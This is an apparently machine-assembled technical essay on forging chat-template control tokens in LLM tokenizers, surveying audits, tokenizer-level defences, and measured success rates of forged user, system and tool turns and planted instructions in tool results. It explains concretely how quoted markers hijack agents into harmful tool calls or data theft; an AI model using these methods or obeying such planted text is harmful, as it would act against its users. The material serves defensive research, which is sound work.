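Some added tokens match more than their exact spelling. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation*, a developer can have the tokenizer look for an added token in the normalised text. If normalisation lowercases the text, the added token "yesterday" also matches "Yesterday". A filter that searches the original text for the token's exact spelling would miss this variant.

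### Settings in tiktoken and Hugging Face's library

OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, makes the programmer choose what should happen to a marker. The source code in Gemfury's *tiktoken / core.py* gives these results for the marker that ends a document:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Default | An error |
| The marker is in `allowed_special` | 50256 |
| `disallowed_special` is empty | 27, 91, 437, 1659, 5239, 91, 29 |

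The seven ordinary tokens spell an opening angle bracket, a vertical bar, "end", "of", "text", another bar and a closing bracket.

The default error keeps the marker away from the model but also stops the program. LangChain's *from tiktoken encoder* describes a tool that splits documents into pieces, measures their length with tiktoken and keeps the default, so a document that quotes the marker can stop the program before it calls a model. krzysztop's coding assistant likewise rejected files that taught how chat markers work. An error also lets anyone who can edit a shared document stop the programs that read it, as Anthropic's test string once did.

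For untrusted text, encoding the marker as ordinary tokens is usually better, and a tokenizer in PyTorch does this. tiktoken's error message explains how, but it first suggests adding the marker to `allowed_special`. If a developer does that for user messages, the error goes away, but the tokenizer turns every quoted marker into a reserved identifier.

The returned identifiers are also worth checking. In the copy of the code that Gemfury hosts, a function that returns tokens as a numerical array passes the full list of special tokens to the encoder, regardless of which ones the caller allows. With `disallowed_special` empty, it would return 50256 where the normal function returns the seven ordinary tokens. The changelog in openSUSE's *File tiktoken-0.12.0.obscpio of Package python-tiktoken* lists a fix to this function's handling of special tokens in version 0.11.0.

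Hugging Face's library has a setting called `split_special_tokens`, which Willison dates to August 2023. When turned on, it splits Phi-3-mini's marker into six ordinary tokens. It is off by default, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*.

The setting applies to everything in a call to the tokenizer. If a server renders the prompt as one string and then tokenizes it with the setting on, the tokenizer also encodes the template's own markers as ordinary text, and the prompt no longer has real turn boundaries. To use the setting safely, the server has to tokenize the messages separately from the template.

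Few people seem to use this setting. In *Token Injection*, a talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe, Ding, Xu and colleagues report that about 0% of open models turn it on. They add in their slides that serving software leaves it off by default, but they don't explain why.

### Two audits of deployed tokenizers

Two research groups examined popular tokenizers in September 2026. Yang and colleagues started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. They dropped 120 without a chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would load only by running code from the model's repository, which left 256.

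For each model, they rendered sample conversations to see which reserved identifiers the template writes. They then put the matching strings into a user message and checked whether the tokenizer produced any of those identifiers. They tried each string alone, inside a sentence, repeated, surrounded by line breaks, and in full-width and normalised forms.

All 256 tokenizers turned at least one such string into a reserved identifier, so a user could forge a marker in any of them. In 2024 Willison suggested that the library's function for applying chat templates should deal with the problem, and asked for confirmation. The audit shows that it doesn't, since users could still forge markers through that function in 99.6% of the models.

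With `split_special_tokens` on, 56.6% remained forgeable. The result depends heavily on who made the model:

| Family | Models | Forgeable by default | Forgeable with the setting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 100% | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 100% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 100% | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 100% | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 100% | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 100% | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 100% | 0% |
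| Google | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Other | 132 | 100% | 50.8% |

Zhan and colleagues took the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face whose tokenizers loaded without custom code. They encoded every added token with the setting on and off. They counted a token as exposed if it stayed whole both times and an attacker could place it in the prompt by writing its string in a message.

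Many popular models are copies or adaptations of others and share a tokenizer, so Zhan and colleagues also grouped the 400 models by how their tokenizers behave, which gave 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of these, or about half, the setting leaves between 1 and 19 tool or reasoning markers exposed, with a median of 4. These 33 configurations cover 255 of the 400 models, or 64%. The share of models is higher than the share of configurations because some affected configurations, such as Qwen's, are used by many derived models.

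The percentages aren't directly comparable. Yang and colleagues counted only tokens that a template inserts in their sample conversations, whereas Zhan and colleagues excluded tokens that appear in the prompt even without the attacker's text. The audits also covered mostly the same models, so they aren't independent samples. Even so, two groups using different definitions found the same gap in the same kind of marker.

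### Why the setting misses tool and reasoning markers

Each added token in a Hugging Face tokenizer file has a flag that declares it special or not. The flag does not affect the initial search for added tokens. A program shown on Docs.rs searches for all of them and keeps the flag only as extra information. A marker therefore becomes a reserved identifier even if it is declared not special.

`split_special_tokens` splits only the tokens flagged as special and leaves the others whole, without any warning. Yang and colleagues found at least one control token declared not special in 56.2% of models, almost exactly the share of models in which control tokens could still be forged. The markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning survived most often.

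Qwen3.8-27B, for example, has a template that writes eight control tokens, and six of them are not special. The setting protects only the other two. Zhan and colleagues give figures for individual models:

| Model | Added tokens the setting leaves whole | Tool and reasoning markers among them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 6 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7 | 7 |
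| Seed-OSS-36B | 6 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0 | 0 |

Developers probably don't declare these markers special because decoding could then remove them from the model's output. According to Hugging Face, a program can skip special tokens when it turns identifiers back into text. This is convenient for turn markers, which a user doesn't need to see. But a parser that searches the decoded reply for a tool_call tag would find nothing if decoding had removed the tag. Declaring the tag not special keeps it in the text for the parser, but also means that `split_special_tokens` doesn't apply to it.

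Changing the flag would close the gap but might break the parser. The change is possible, though, since Ministral-3-8B has a tool role in its template and declares all twelve of its control tokens special. A server for such a model has to either keep special tokens when it decodes a tool call or recognise the call by its identifiers.

The gap matters most for agents, because web pages, e-mails and files usually reach them as tool results. A page that contains the marker for the end of a tool result could close the real result early and open a false one. Zhan and colleagues confirmed that vLLM 0.11.0 passes markers in user messages and tool results to the model as reserved identifiers. In their tests, forged tool markers were more effective when encoded as those identifiers on every exposed model.

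tiktoken has no equivalent gap in its own code. It keeps a single list of special tokens, and `disallowed_special` applies to all of them.

### Nameless tokenization

Yang and colleagues propose removing the search for added tokens from the path that message text takes. They call the result nameless tokenization, because a control token keeps its identifier but no longer has a string that the encoder will turn into it. An engineer first prepares a content encoder:

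1. Save the model's tokenizer to a file.
2. Empty the table of added tokens.
3. Remove the step that automatically puts markers at the start or end of a text.
4. Load the edited file as a second tokenizer.

For each prompt, the harness then does the following:

1. Render the chat template with a placeholder where each message should go.
2. Cut the result at every control token. Only the template can have written these, since the messages aren't there yet. Replace each one with its identifier.
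3. Put the messages back in place of the placeholders.
4. Encode each unbroken stretch of text between control tokens with the content encoder.
5. Join the identifiers in order.

For the question about @@MODEL@@, the template layer writes identifiers 900, 902 and 901 directly. The content encoder encodes "What does @@MODEL@@ do?" as a single string, producing only ordinary tokens. Identifier 901 now appears only once, at the start of the model's turn.

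Let C be the set of reserved identifiers that the template writes, and let E(t) be the identifiers that the encoder produces for a text t. Nobody can forge a marker if E(t) and C share no members for any t. An ordinary tokenizer violates this condition when t is the marker itself. The content encoder meets it for every t, provided that the emptied table was the only way to map a string to an identifier in C. Nobody then has to list the spellings an attacker might use, which OpenClaw's developers had to do for its boundary markers.

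Nameless tokenization is consistent with the proof that no sanitiser can be inert, reversible and transparent at once, because the proof concerns functions that rewrite text for a fixed parser. Nameless tokenization changes the parser and leaves the text alone, so a quoted marker no longer acts as a control token, but every character still reaches the model. This is why ordinary encoding did so much better than deletion or placeholders when Yang and colleagues had models copy and count markers in a log.

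On all 296 test prompts without an attack, the new method produced the same identifiers as standard tokenization. Those prompts were short classification and reading tasks, so the result is weaker evidence about long conversations with tool calls. Some templates might also edit a message as they insert it, for example by trimming spaces, and with a placeholder that code would act on the placeholder instead of the message. A team should compare the two methods on its own conversations before switching.

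The guarantee holds only until identifiers are turned back into text. If a server stores the finished prompt as a string and later tokenizes that string in the standard way, the user's @@MODEL@@ becomes control token 901. A caller who can send identifiers instead of text can also send 901 directly. The harness therefore has to store messages separately, apply the template again for each request, and accept identifiers only from trusted code.

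### The source-aware encoder

Zhan and colleagues reach the same end by dividing the prompt according to who wrote each part:

1. Mark every stretch of the prompt that holds untrusted text, such as a tool result.
2. Encode the trusted text before it with the standard tokenizer.
3. Encode the untrusted text with a copy of the tokenizer that doesn't search for added tokens but is otherwise the same.
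4. Encode the trusted text after it with the standard tokenizer.
5. Join the identifiers.

This is easier to fit into a harness that already builds its prompts from labelled parts. But the protection depends on the labels. If a programmer forgets to mark the text from a new tool as untrusted, the standard tokenizer will turn any marker in it into a reserved identifier. Nameless tokenization doesn't need labels, because it treats every message, including the system message, as ordinary text.

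Encoding the parts separately can also change the tokens where they meet, since BPE can't merge characters across the boundary. The effect is small. In 120 test cases for each of two models, prompts with no split markers grew by at most one token on Qwen3-8B and by none on Llama-3.1-8B. Nameless tokenization avoids this by encoding neighbouring template and message text together.

The source-aware encoder changes the tokens within untrusted text only if that text contains a marker. Zhan and colleagues encoded 545 attack-free tool outputs from one agent benchmark and 17 from another, using the tokenizers of three models. The source-aware encoder produced the same tokens as the standard one every time.

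They also warn of two shortcuts that appear to work. One is to turn on `split_special_tokens` for the untrusted text. Developers normally declare turn markers special, so a test with a turn marker will pass, but the tool markers in the same text will still become reserved identifiers.

The other way is to skip the search by calling the BPE code directly, but this also skips the steps that prepare text for BPE. The direct call drops spaces at the start of a text, loses accents that Unicode stores as separate characters, and returns nothing for an emoji. An engineer would naturally test it with chat markers, which come out correctly because they contain only ASCII characters. A better test encodes a sentence with a leading space, a separate accent and an emoji, decodes the result and compares it with the original.

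### Reserved identifiers inside the ordinary vocabulary

Both repairs assume that only the search for added tokens can produce a reserved identifier. This holds if the reserved identifiers lie outside BPE's vocabulary. In Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, five tool-marker identifiers lie inside it, so BPE might still merge the characters of a tool marker into the reserved token even without the search.

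Zhan and colleagues handle this case with a constrained encoder. It treats encoding as a search for a route through the text:

1. Put a point before the first byte, between each pair of neighbouring bytes, and after the last byte.
2. For every vocabulary entry that spells the bytes between two points, draw an arrow from the earlier point to the later one.
3. Delete every arrow that stands for a reserved identifier.
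4. Take the route from the first point to the last that uses the fewest arrows.

Suppose a vocabulary has ordinary tokens for "@", "T" and "@T", and a reserved token for "@T@". The shortest way to encode the text "@T@" is normally the single reserved token. If the tokenizer excludes that token, the shortest encoding is "@T" followed by "@". Any text can still be encoded without reserved tokens, because the vocabulary has an ordinary token for each of the 256 possible bytes.

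On Kimi-K2, the constrained encoder kept out all five identifiers and preserved every byte of the text. But BPE doesn't always pick the fewest tokens, so the constrained encoder could split harmless text in a way unfamiliar to the model. An engineer could limit this by using the constrained encoder only when the normal encoding of an untrusted text contains a reserved identifier.

Before relying on either repair, a team should check whether any of the template's reserved identifiers belongs to the model's ordinary vocabulary. The guarantee depends on this check, which takes one pass over the tokenizer file.

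Neither repair affects the other parsers in the inventory. The stop parser still searches characters, so @@END@@ in a decoded reply still closes the session.

### When someone else runs the tokenizer

Users of a hosted model send text, and the provider decides how to tokenize it. OpenClaw states that OpenAI and Anthropic already sanitise the requests they receive. Users can't inspect that step and may not know which strings it covers.

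A team using an open model may depend on a server that it can't modify, and vendors differ in how seriously they take the problem. Ding and colleagues found that several serving programs could crash when an ordinary text message contained markers reserved for images and video. By the time of the talk, vLLM, Google, NVIDIA's cloud service and Microsoft had fixed the faults reported to them. Four other projects had not responded, and the developers of MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, didn't consider it a vulnerability. Fixing such a crash doesn't necessarily stop the server from turning other quoted markers into reserved identifiers.

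Some servers accept token identifiers as well as text, so a team can bypass the server's tokenizer. Both research groups did this in their experiments by tokenizing the prompts themselves and sending the identifiers to vLLM. The harness must then also apply the chat template, and it needs the exact tokenizer and template for the model in use.

OpenClaw lets its users choose among many servers, so it removes chat markers from the text instead of relying on the tokenizer. Its documentation lists vLLM, SGLang and LM Studio among the servers that sometimes turn quoted markers into reserved token IDs, which an attacker could use to forge an assistant or system turn in a fetched page. The code that wraps all outside content also removes the markers, so the protection covers every tool that uses the wrapper. Users can turn off wrapping for some sources, but OpenClaw advises doing so only for debugging.

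The protection depends on which markers are listed. The list in OpenClaw's documentation includes the role and turn markers of Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and gpt-oss, but not tool or reasoning markers, or any markers of DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi.

OpenClaw recommends a server setting that splits markers, but this may not close the gap, because `split_special_tokens` does not split Qwen's tool markers. A web page containing the marker that closes a Qwen tool result could therefore get past both the setting and OpenClaw's own removal of markers, unless OpenClaw's code removes more than its documentation lists.

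A separate sanitiser in OpenClaw removes tool_call tags and other internal markup from replies just before the user sees them. This keeps leaked markup out of the chat window but doesn't protect the tokenizer. It could also remove a tag that the model was trying to explain.

A team that has to rewrite text for an open model can build a better list from the model's published files. The list should include the tool and reasoning markers and every added token that the chat template uses, whether or not the files mark it as special. It shouldn't include every added token, because developers can add any string, even an ordinary word.

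The harness can then insert a hyphen into each match and run the model's tokenizer on the result. If the output still contains a reserved identifier, the rewriting has missed a form that the tokenizer accepts, and the harness can withhold the text from the server.

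## When a language model follows text that no longer parses as a command

When a tokenizer encodes a quoted chat marker as ordinary text, the model receives all of the marker's characters but no reserved identifier. Inserting a hyphen into the marker has much the same result. The model may still treat the text as the start of a new turn, because it can recognise a turn boundary from its appearance.

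An engineer can prove that a parser will find no command in a sanitised text, but can't prove that a language model won't follow instructions in it, because the model has no fixed rule for what counts as a command. Researchers instead plant instructions in test prompts and measure how often the model follows them. This attack success rate depends on the model, the task and the wording of the instruction.

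### How a model works out who is speaking

Ye and colleagues looked for a representation of the speaker's role inside the model. They put each passage of ordinary web text between the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool result. They then trained a classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. The passages were the same for every role, so the classifier could learn only from differences the markers caused.

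In a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average reasoning score of 85%. The score was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation inside user markers. Ye and colleagues also tested four models on 200 real conversations. User-written text still scored 76% to 88% as user text when the markers labelled it a tool result.

Breaking the markers around a planted request may therefore not change who appears to have written it. In 1,000 further trials, an agent read a web page containing a request to upload a private file. The agent complied in 2% of the trials where the request scored lowest as user text, and in 70% of those where it scored highest.

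These experiments show that style can outweigh a marker. They don't show how much effect a marker's reserved identifier has beyond the effect of its appearance. Measuring that requires a test that keeps the text the same and changes only the encoding.

### Separating a marker's appearance from its identifier

Yang and colleagues ran such a test on five open-weight models with 296 short classification and reading tasks. They added an instruction to the end of each text, telling the model to drop its task and reply with a particular string. An attack succeeded if that string appeared in the reply. Only the text before the instruction changed. The forged markers closed the user's message, added a one-word assistant reply and opened a new user turn.

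| What came before the instruction | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No marker | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% |
| Real markers, encoded as ordinary text | 92.8% |
| Real markers, encoded as reserved identifiers | 99.9% |

The appearance of a turn boundary added 30.4 points, and the reserved identifiers added only another 7.1. Misspelled markers worked as well as correctly spelled ones in ordinary text.

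The averages don't show how much the models differed. Ministral-3-8B followed the instruction 3.0% of the time without markers, 67.2% with markers as ordinary text, and 100% with reserved identifiers. The other four models followed it at least 98% of the time with ordinary-text markers, so reserved identifiers could raise their rates by at most two percentage points.

The wording of the instruction mattered too. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test with a request for a verification code, the request succeeded 85.0% of the time without any marker. Ordinary-text markers raised this to 92.0%, and reserved identifiers raised it to 90.8%.

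Yang and colleagues also forged system messages and tool results, and compared ordinary encoding with three ways of rewriting the markers:

| Forgery | No defence | Delete markers | Placeholder | Full-width look-alikes | Encode as ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User turn | 99.9% | 74.6% | 77.8% | 94.7% | 92.8% |
| System turn | 46.9% | 64.5% | 61.8% | 59.7% | 68.0% |
| Tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 64.4% | 23.8% | 7.4% |

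Deleting the markers worked best against forged user turns, probably because it removed most of what made the text look like a turn boundary. The role names and the fake reply remained, so the text still resembled a conversation. Replacing the markers with full-width look-alikes preserved their shape and barely helped.

Every defence made forged system turns succeed more often. On Llama-3.1-8B, encoding the control tokens as ordinary text raised the success rate from 25.7% to 90.9%. When the forgery is encoded with reserved identifiers, it moves the planted instruction out of the user's message and into a separate system turn, whereas ordinary text leaves the instruction in the user's message, which the model is about to answer.

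For forged tool results, ordinary encoding cut the rate from 33.1% to 7.4%. Only two of the five models have a tool role in their templates, and almost all the improvement came from Qwen-3.8-27B, where the rate fell from 66.2% to 14.5%. On Ministral-3-8B, a placeholder raised the rate from zero to 76.7%. Yang and colleagues give no reason for that jump, but it shows that a sanitiser can do harm.

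The increase for system turns matters less than it seems, because an attacker can choose whichever forgery works best. Without a defence, the best attack in this test succeeded 99.9% of the time. With ordinary encoding, the best attack was the misspelled marker, which succeeded 93.0% of the time, so fixing the tokenizer alone would have stopped few determined attackers.

### A warning in the system message

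The system message in those tests stated the task and nothing else. Yang and colleagues then added a short warning that the user message was data and that the model should ignore any instructions inside it. They repeated the main attacks:

| Model | No marker | Misspelled markers | Real markers, reserved identifiers | Real markers, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 2.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
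| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 54.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 23.0% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 65.2% | 36.1% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

On Llama and Ministral, the warning stopped nearly all plain instructions but almost none of those behind reserved identifiers. The model treats a forged boundary as the end of the user's message, so a warning about that message no longer seems to cover what follows. When the boundary is encoded as ordinary text, the instruction appears to remain in the message, and the warning works much more often.

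The warning and the tokenizer fix therefore work best together on these two models. On Gemma the warning was nearly enough alone, and on GPT-OSS neither measure helped. Qwen followed the plain instruction more often than any forged user turn, so an attacker would gain nothing by forging one. But forged tool results still succeeded 53.4% of the time on Qwen with the warning, and encoding the markers as ordinary text reduced that to 0.7%.

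### The same bytes in a tool result

Zhan and colleagues put their forged markers in tool results from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool's response contains an instruction to call another tool. Some of these calls would do direct harm and others would steal the user's data. They sampled 400 cases of each type and counted an attack as successful if the model's next reply called the attacker's tool.

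Each case had a version with reserved identifiers and a version with ordinary tokens, and both decoded to the same bytes. Ordinary encoding made the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might itself affect the model. Zhan and colleagues therefore made a third version that kept the reserved identifiers but split some ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result to match the length. The extra tokens changed the success rate by at most 1.7 points.

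The table compares the two versions of equal length. In the "words only" column, plain labels such as "System:" replace the markers. Because of rounding, some gaps differ slightly from the difference between the rates shown.

| Model | Attack | Reserved identifiers | Ordinary tokens | Gap in points | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 90.0% | 89.5% | 0.5 | 41.6% |
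| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58.2 | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 99.2% | 49.1% | 50.2 | 53.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 71.1% | 11.1% | 60.0 | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 92.7% | 27.2% | 65.5 | 8.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 84.8% | 26.2% | 58.6 | 31.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 78.6% | 39.3% | 39.3 | 57.8% |

On three of the four model families, the reserved identifiers added 39 to 66 points. Without them, the forged markers did worse than plain role labels on Llama and Seed-OSS.

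Qwen3-8B relied much more on the text. Capitalising the first letter of each marker cut the success rate of the ordinary-token version by 39 points on Qwen3-8B, but changed it by less than 10 on the other models. Qwen3-8B also writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned the reasoning off, the ordinary-token version fell from 75.3% to 35.8% on direct harm, and the gap grew to 49.8 points. The model apparently needs to reason about the ordinary text to conclude that a new turn has begun.

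Zhan and colleagues suggest that models learn to rely on reserved identifiers during instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The identifiers appear only at real boundaries in that training. In all three pairs of models they compared, the instruction-tuned version gave the identifiers more weight than the original did.

The gaps were smaller in AgentDojo, a benchmark that runs complete tasks and checks whether the attacker's goal was reached. Across 409 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, using reserved identifiers instead of ordinary tokens raised the attack success rate by 10.3 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on the larger Qwen3-32B. On a set of banking tasks, attacks on Llama succeeded 22.5% of the time with reserved identifiers and 6.7% with ordinary tokens.

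The usual tokenizer setting often leaves tool markers whole. In InjecAgent, a forgery made only of tool markers gave gaps of 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models that Zhan and colleagues tested. On all four, it was a weaker attack than a forged system turn.

Zhan and colleagues found that other ordinary tokens can restore much of the effect, so ordinary encoding is only a partial defence even where the gap is large.

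### An earlier study that found no effect

*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), by Deng and colleagues, had already tested Qwen3-8B with markers encoded as reserved tokens and with the same markers split into single characters. Splitting the markers lowered the probability of the attacker's tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%, but removing their brackets lowered it to 0.05%. Deng and colleagues concluded that the model responds to tag-like syntax and that the special tokens aren't essential.

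Zhan and colleagues attribute the missing effect to a ceiling. When the probability starts at almost 100%, the attack can weaken a lot with little change in that probability, because the attacker's tool may still be by far the most likely choice. They took a similar measurement on their own cases, using the same kind of split. On Qwen3-8B, the probability fell from 99.998% to 99.860%, which agrees with the earlier result. On Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

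Zhan and colleagues also let Qwen3-8B write complete replies, and in that test the same split cut the attack's success by 54 points. A complete reply can fail to call any tool, which the probability measurement couldn't detect because they supplied the opening of a tool call and measured only which tool name came next.

Zhan and colleagues may not have repeated the measurement exactly, since Deng and colleagues describe measuring the token that opens the call. Deng and colleagues also used a template optimised for the attack, while Zhan and colleagues used a fixed one. The ceiling remains the best explanation, because a starting probability of 100.00% would hide an effect in either measurement. The earlier result is therefore weak evidence that reserved identifiers don't matter, even on Qwen3-8B.

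### Why the two studies disagree about Llama

Yang et al. and Zhan et al. both tested Llama-3.1-8B. With the bare system message, the identifiers made a difference of 0.3 points in Yang et al.'s study. In Zhan et al.'s study, they made a difference of 58.2 points on direct harm and 50.2 on data stealing. Neither group ran the other's test, so any explanation for the gap is an inference from what they published.

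A ceiling effect probably explains most of the difference here too. In the first study, markers in ordinary text already succeeded 99.7% of the time on Llama, so reserved identifiers couldn't add more than 0.3 points. With the warning in the system message, the ordinary-text rate fell to 50.0% and the gap grew to 48.3 points, close to the second study's figures. Ministral's results also support this explanation, since it was the only model that was well below the ceiling and had a large gap under the bare message.

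The ceiling doesn't explain why ordinary-text markers were so effective. They raised Llama's rate from about 63% to 99.7% in the first study but did worse than plain role labels in the second. The results may differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. A label such as "System:" already suggests a change of speaker, while the first study's plain instruction had no label.

The location of the instruction probably matters too. Yang and colleagues put it in a user message, where requests normally appear. Even if the model detects that a second user turn is forged, the text still comes from the user. The model has more reason to ignore instructions in a tool result, unless something leads it to treat the result as finished. The warning may have given the model a similar reason to ignore instructions in the user message. A direct test would put the same forgery in both places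 and keep everything else fixed.

The studies also counted success differently. A model could succeed in the first by printing a string anywhere in its reply, whereas the second required a tool call. Printing a string is easier, which may have helped push the first study's rates towards 100%. But the gap remained when Zhan and colleagues used a stricter criterion that also required the call to include every necessary argument, with Llama's gap on direct harm falling only from 58.2 to 51.8 points.

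The structure of the forged text can't explain the disagreement. Zhan and colleagues tested one much like the other group's, with a fake assistant reply followed by a new user turn. On Llama, it succeeded 100% of the time with reserved identifiers and 45.4% of the time without them. Switching the forged role from system to user changed the gap on Llama by no more than three points.

The second study is more relevant to a team building an agent, because agents read untrusted text mainly as tool results. The first is a warning about chat programs that paste a document into the user's message without telling the model how to treat it, because the tokenizer fix may have almost no visible effect on attacks there.

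### Training a model to separate instructions from data

Training can change how a model responds to a plainly worded instruction, which neither sanitising nor the tokenizer does. StruQ, which Chen, Piet and colleagues published in 2025, trains a model to ignore instructions in the part of the prompt reserved for data. It also deletes control tokens from that part, so it damages quoted markers just as any sanitiser that deletes them does. SecAlign, a successor, uses pairs of replies to train the model to prefer the reply that follows the real instruction over the one that follows the planted instruction.

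ASIDE, by Zverev and colleagues, changes the model's architecture so that the same token has a different internal representation in data than in instructions. Instructional segment embedding (ISE) does something similar by adding a signal to each token that shows which part of the prompt it came from. In both methods, the harness has to label which text is data, but an attacker can't change those labels by writing a marker.

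Attack success rates alone can make such training look better than it is. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, point out that a model can resist a planted instruction by treating it as ordinary content or by leaving it out. In one of their examples, the model has to list the universities in a text where someone has inserted a question asking which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers "California" has followed the planted instruction. A model that includes Stanford in its list has treated the question as text, and one that lists only the other universities has ignored it.

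Their benchmark has 1,168 such cases across translation, editing, listing and counting. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, using Meta's version of SecAlign:

| Training | Followed the planted text | Left it out | Treated it as content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |

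A reply can both follow the planted text and include it as content, so the rows don't add up to 100%. SecAlign did best on two of the three measures, but it left out the planted text more than three times as often as the untrained model.

In the editing tasks, where the model should have changed one thing and kept the rest, SecAlign dropped the planted text 53.5% of the time. A model that does this might also delete instructions from a manual while correcting the spelling. That would damage mentions of commands just as a careless sanitiser does, but engineers would have no rule in the code to inspect.

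Further training can prevent many of these omissions. Hermon and colleagues trained SecAlign to prefer keeping the planted text over dropping it, and dropping it over following it. The training included no editing tasks, yet omissions in those tasks fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the model followed the planted text in only 0.7% of cases. So most of the omissions came from the original training examples, which had taught the model to resist instructions but not to preserve them.

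Separation training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary prompts. Yang and colleagues compared three models that differed only in this training. ASIDE reduced the success rate of every type of forgery to 0.3% or less, but accuracy on prompts without an attack fell from 86.1% to 74.7%. ISE kept accuracy at 85.1% and cut the success rate of forged user turns from 61.1% to 26.0%. Adding ordinary encoding to ISE cut that rate further, to 2.0%, but raised the rate for forged system turns from 20.6% to 63.2%, so a team that combines the two has to test them together.

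*Heads of Security* (2026) adapted ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons before it answers. In the best version, attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time and the model kept 89.6% of its usefulness on a test of separating instructions from data. But the model became worse at calling tools, which is a serious drawback for an agent.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Researchers often test this kind of training on a fixed set of attacks. The test set in *SecOPD* (2026), for example, has six forms of attack, two of which use delimiter-like text to imitate a finished reply. A model can learn to resist those forms without learning to tell instructions from data in general.

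Ye and colleagues make this objection to current defences as a whole. They argue that models memorise known attacks but still can't reliably identify where a text came from. They cite work by Nasr and others in which human attackers routinely reached 100% success against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, a low attack success rate on a fixed test is little evidence that a model will resist an attacker who can see its replies and try again.

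Two recent defences did better against attacks designed to get past them. *SecPO* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on attacks optimised against a model, and cut the attack success rate nearly tenfold compared with Meta's SecAlign. Successful attacks also needed more attempts and cost more.

*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) has the application label each token with its origin and builds the model to use those labels. The success rate of an attacker who had full access to the model and searched automatically for effective wording fell from 50.71% to 1.44%. The success rate of a second automated attack fell from 47.81% to 0.87%. The paper attributes the drop to the labels, which an attacker can't alter by changing the text.

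That argument is sound for the labels, but an attacker doesn't need to alter them and only has to find wording that the model follows despite its label. The two searches rarely found such wording on one 8-billion-parameter model, which is encouraging, but a better search or a patient person might find more.

### Frontier models under attack

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of people attacking frontier models, a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an e-mail or a code comment, and could revise the attack after seeing the model's response. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer.

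Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Claude and GPT models had notably lower rates than the other models, including Meta's SecAlign-70B. General training at a leading laboratory can therefore protect a model better than a specialised method like SecAlign applied to a weaker one.

The success rate per attempt understates what a persistent attacker can achieve. At 0.5%, 200 independent attempts would give an attacker about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and some tasks are much harder to subvert than others. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios. They also had advantages that real attackers usually lack, such as seeing the whole conversation in advance.

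Fake syntax and delimiters were among the most successful strategies against both the GPT and Claude families. If OpenAI and Anthropic sanitised requests during the competition, as OpenClaw says they do, these fakes reached the models as ordinary text and worked because they looked like real syntax and delimiters, as the misspelled markers did in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

Hermon and colleagues found a similar pattern with fixed attacks. Across 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting, models followed a plain planted question 12.0% of the time, and 37.0% of the time when a fake finished reply came before it.

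The results for individual frontier models show that they still resist planted text partly by leaving it out. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 14.8% of the planted questions and left out 32.3%, while Gemini 3 Flash followed 36.6% and left out 9.6%. In a separate test of 252 tool-using tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash never called the attacker's tool, but they left out the planted text in 27% to 47% of cases. The questions in the main test were harmless, so a model that answered one may still refuse a dangerous request.

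These companies have all released newer models since, so the exact rates will soon be out of date. OpenClaw cites the competition when it advises users to choose the newest and strongest model for any agent that can run tools. It calls this the first and cheapest layer of protection, but it also tells users to restrict what the agent can do without approval.

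## Carrying commands outside the text

Callers could no longer control AT&T's network by whistling once Signaling System 7 moved the commands off the voice line. A harness can make the same change by having the stop parser read a separate field and never search the text. Mentions of @@END@@ in the text then don't need to be rewritten.

### The job log in GitHub Actions

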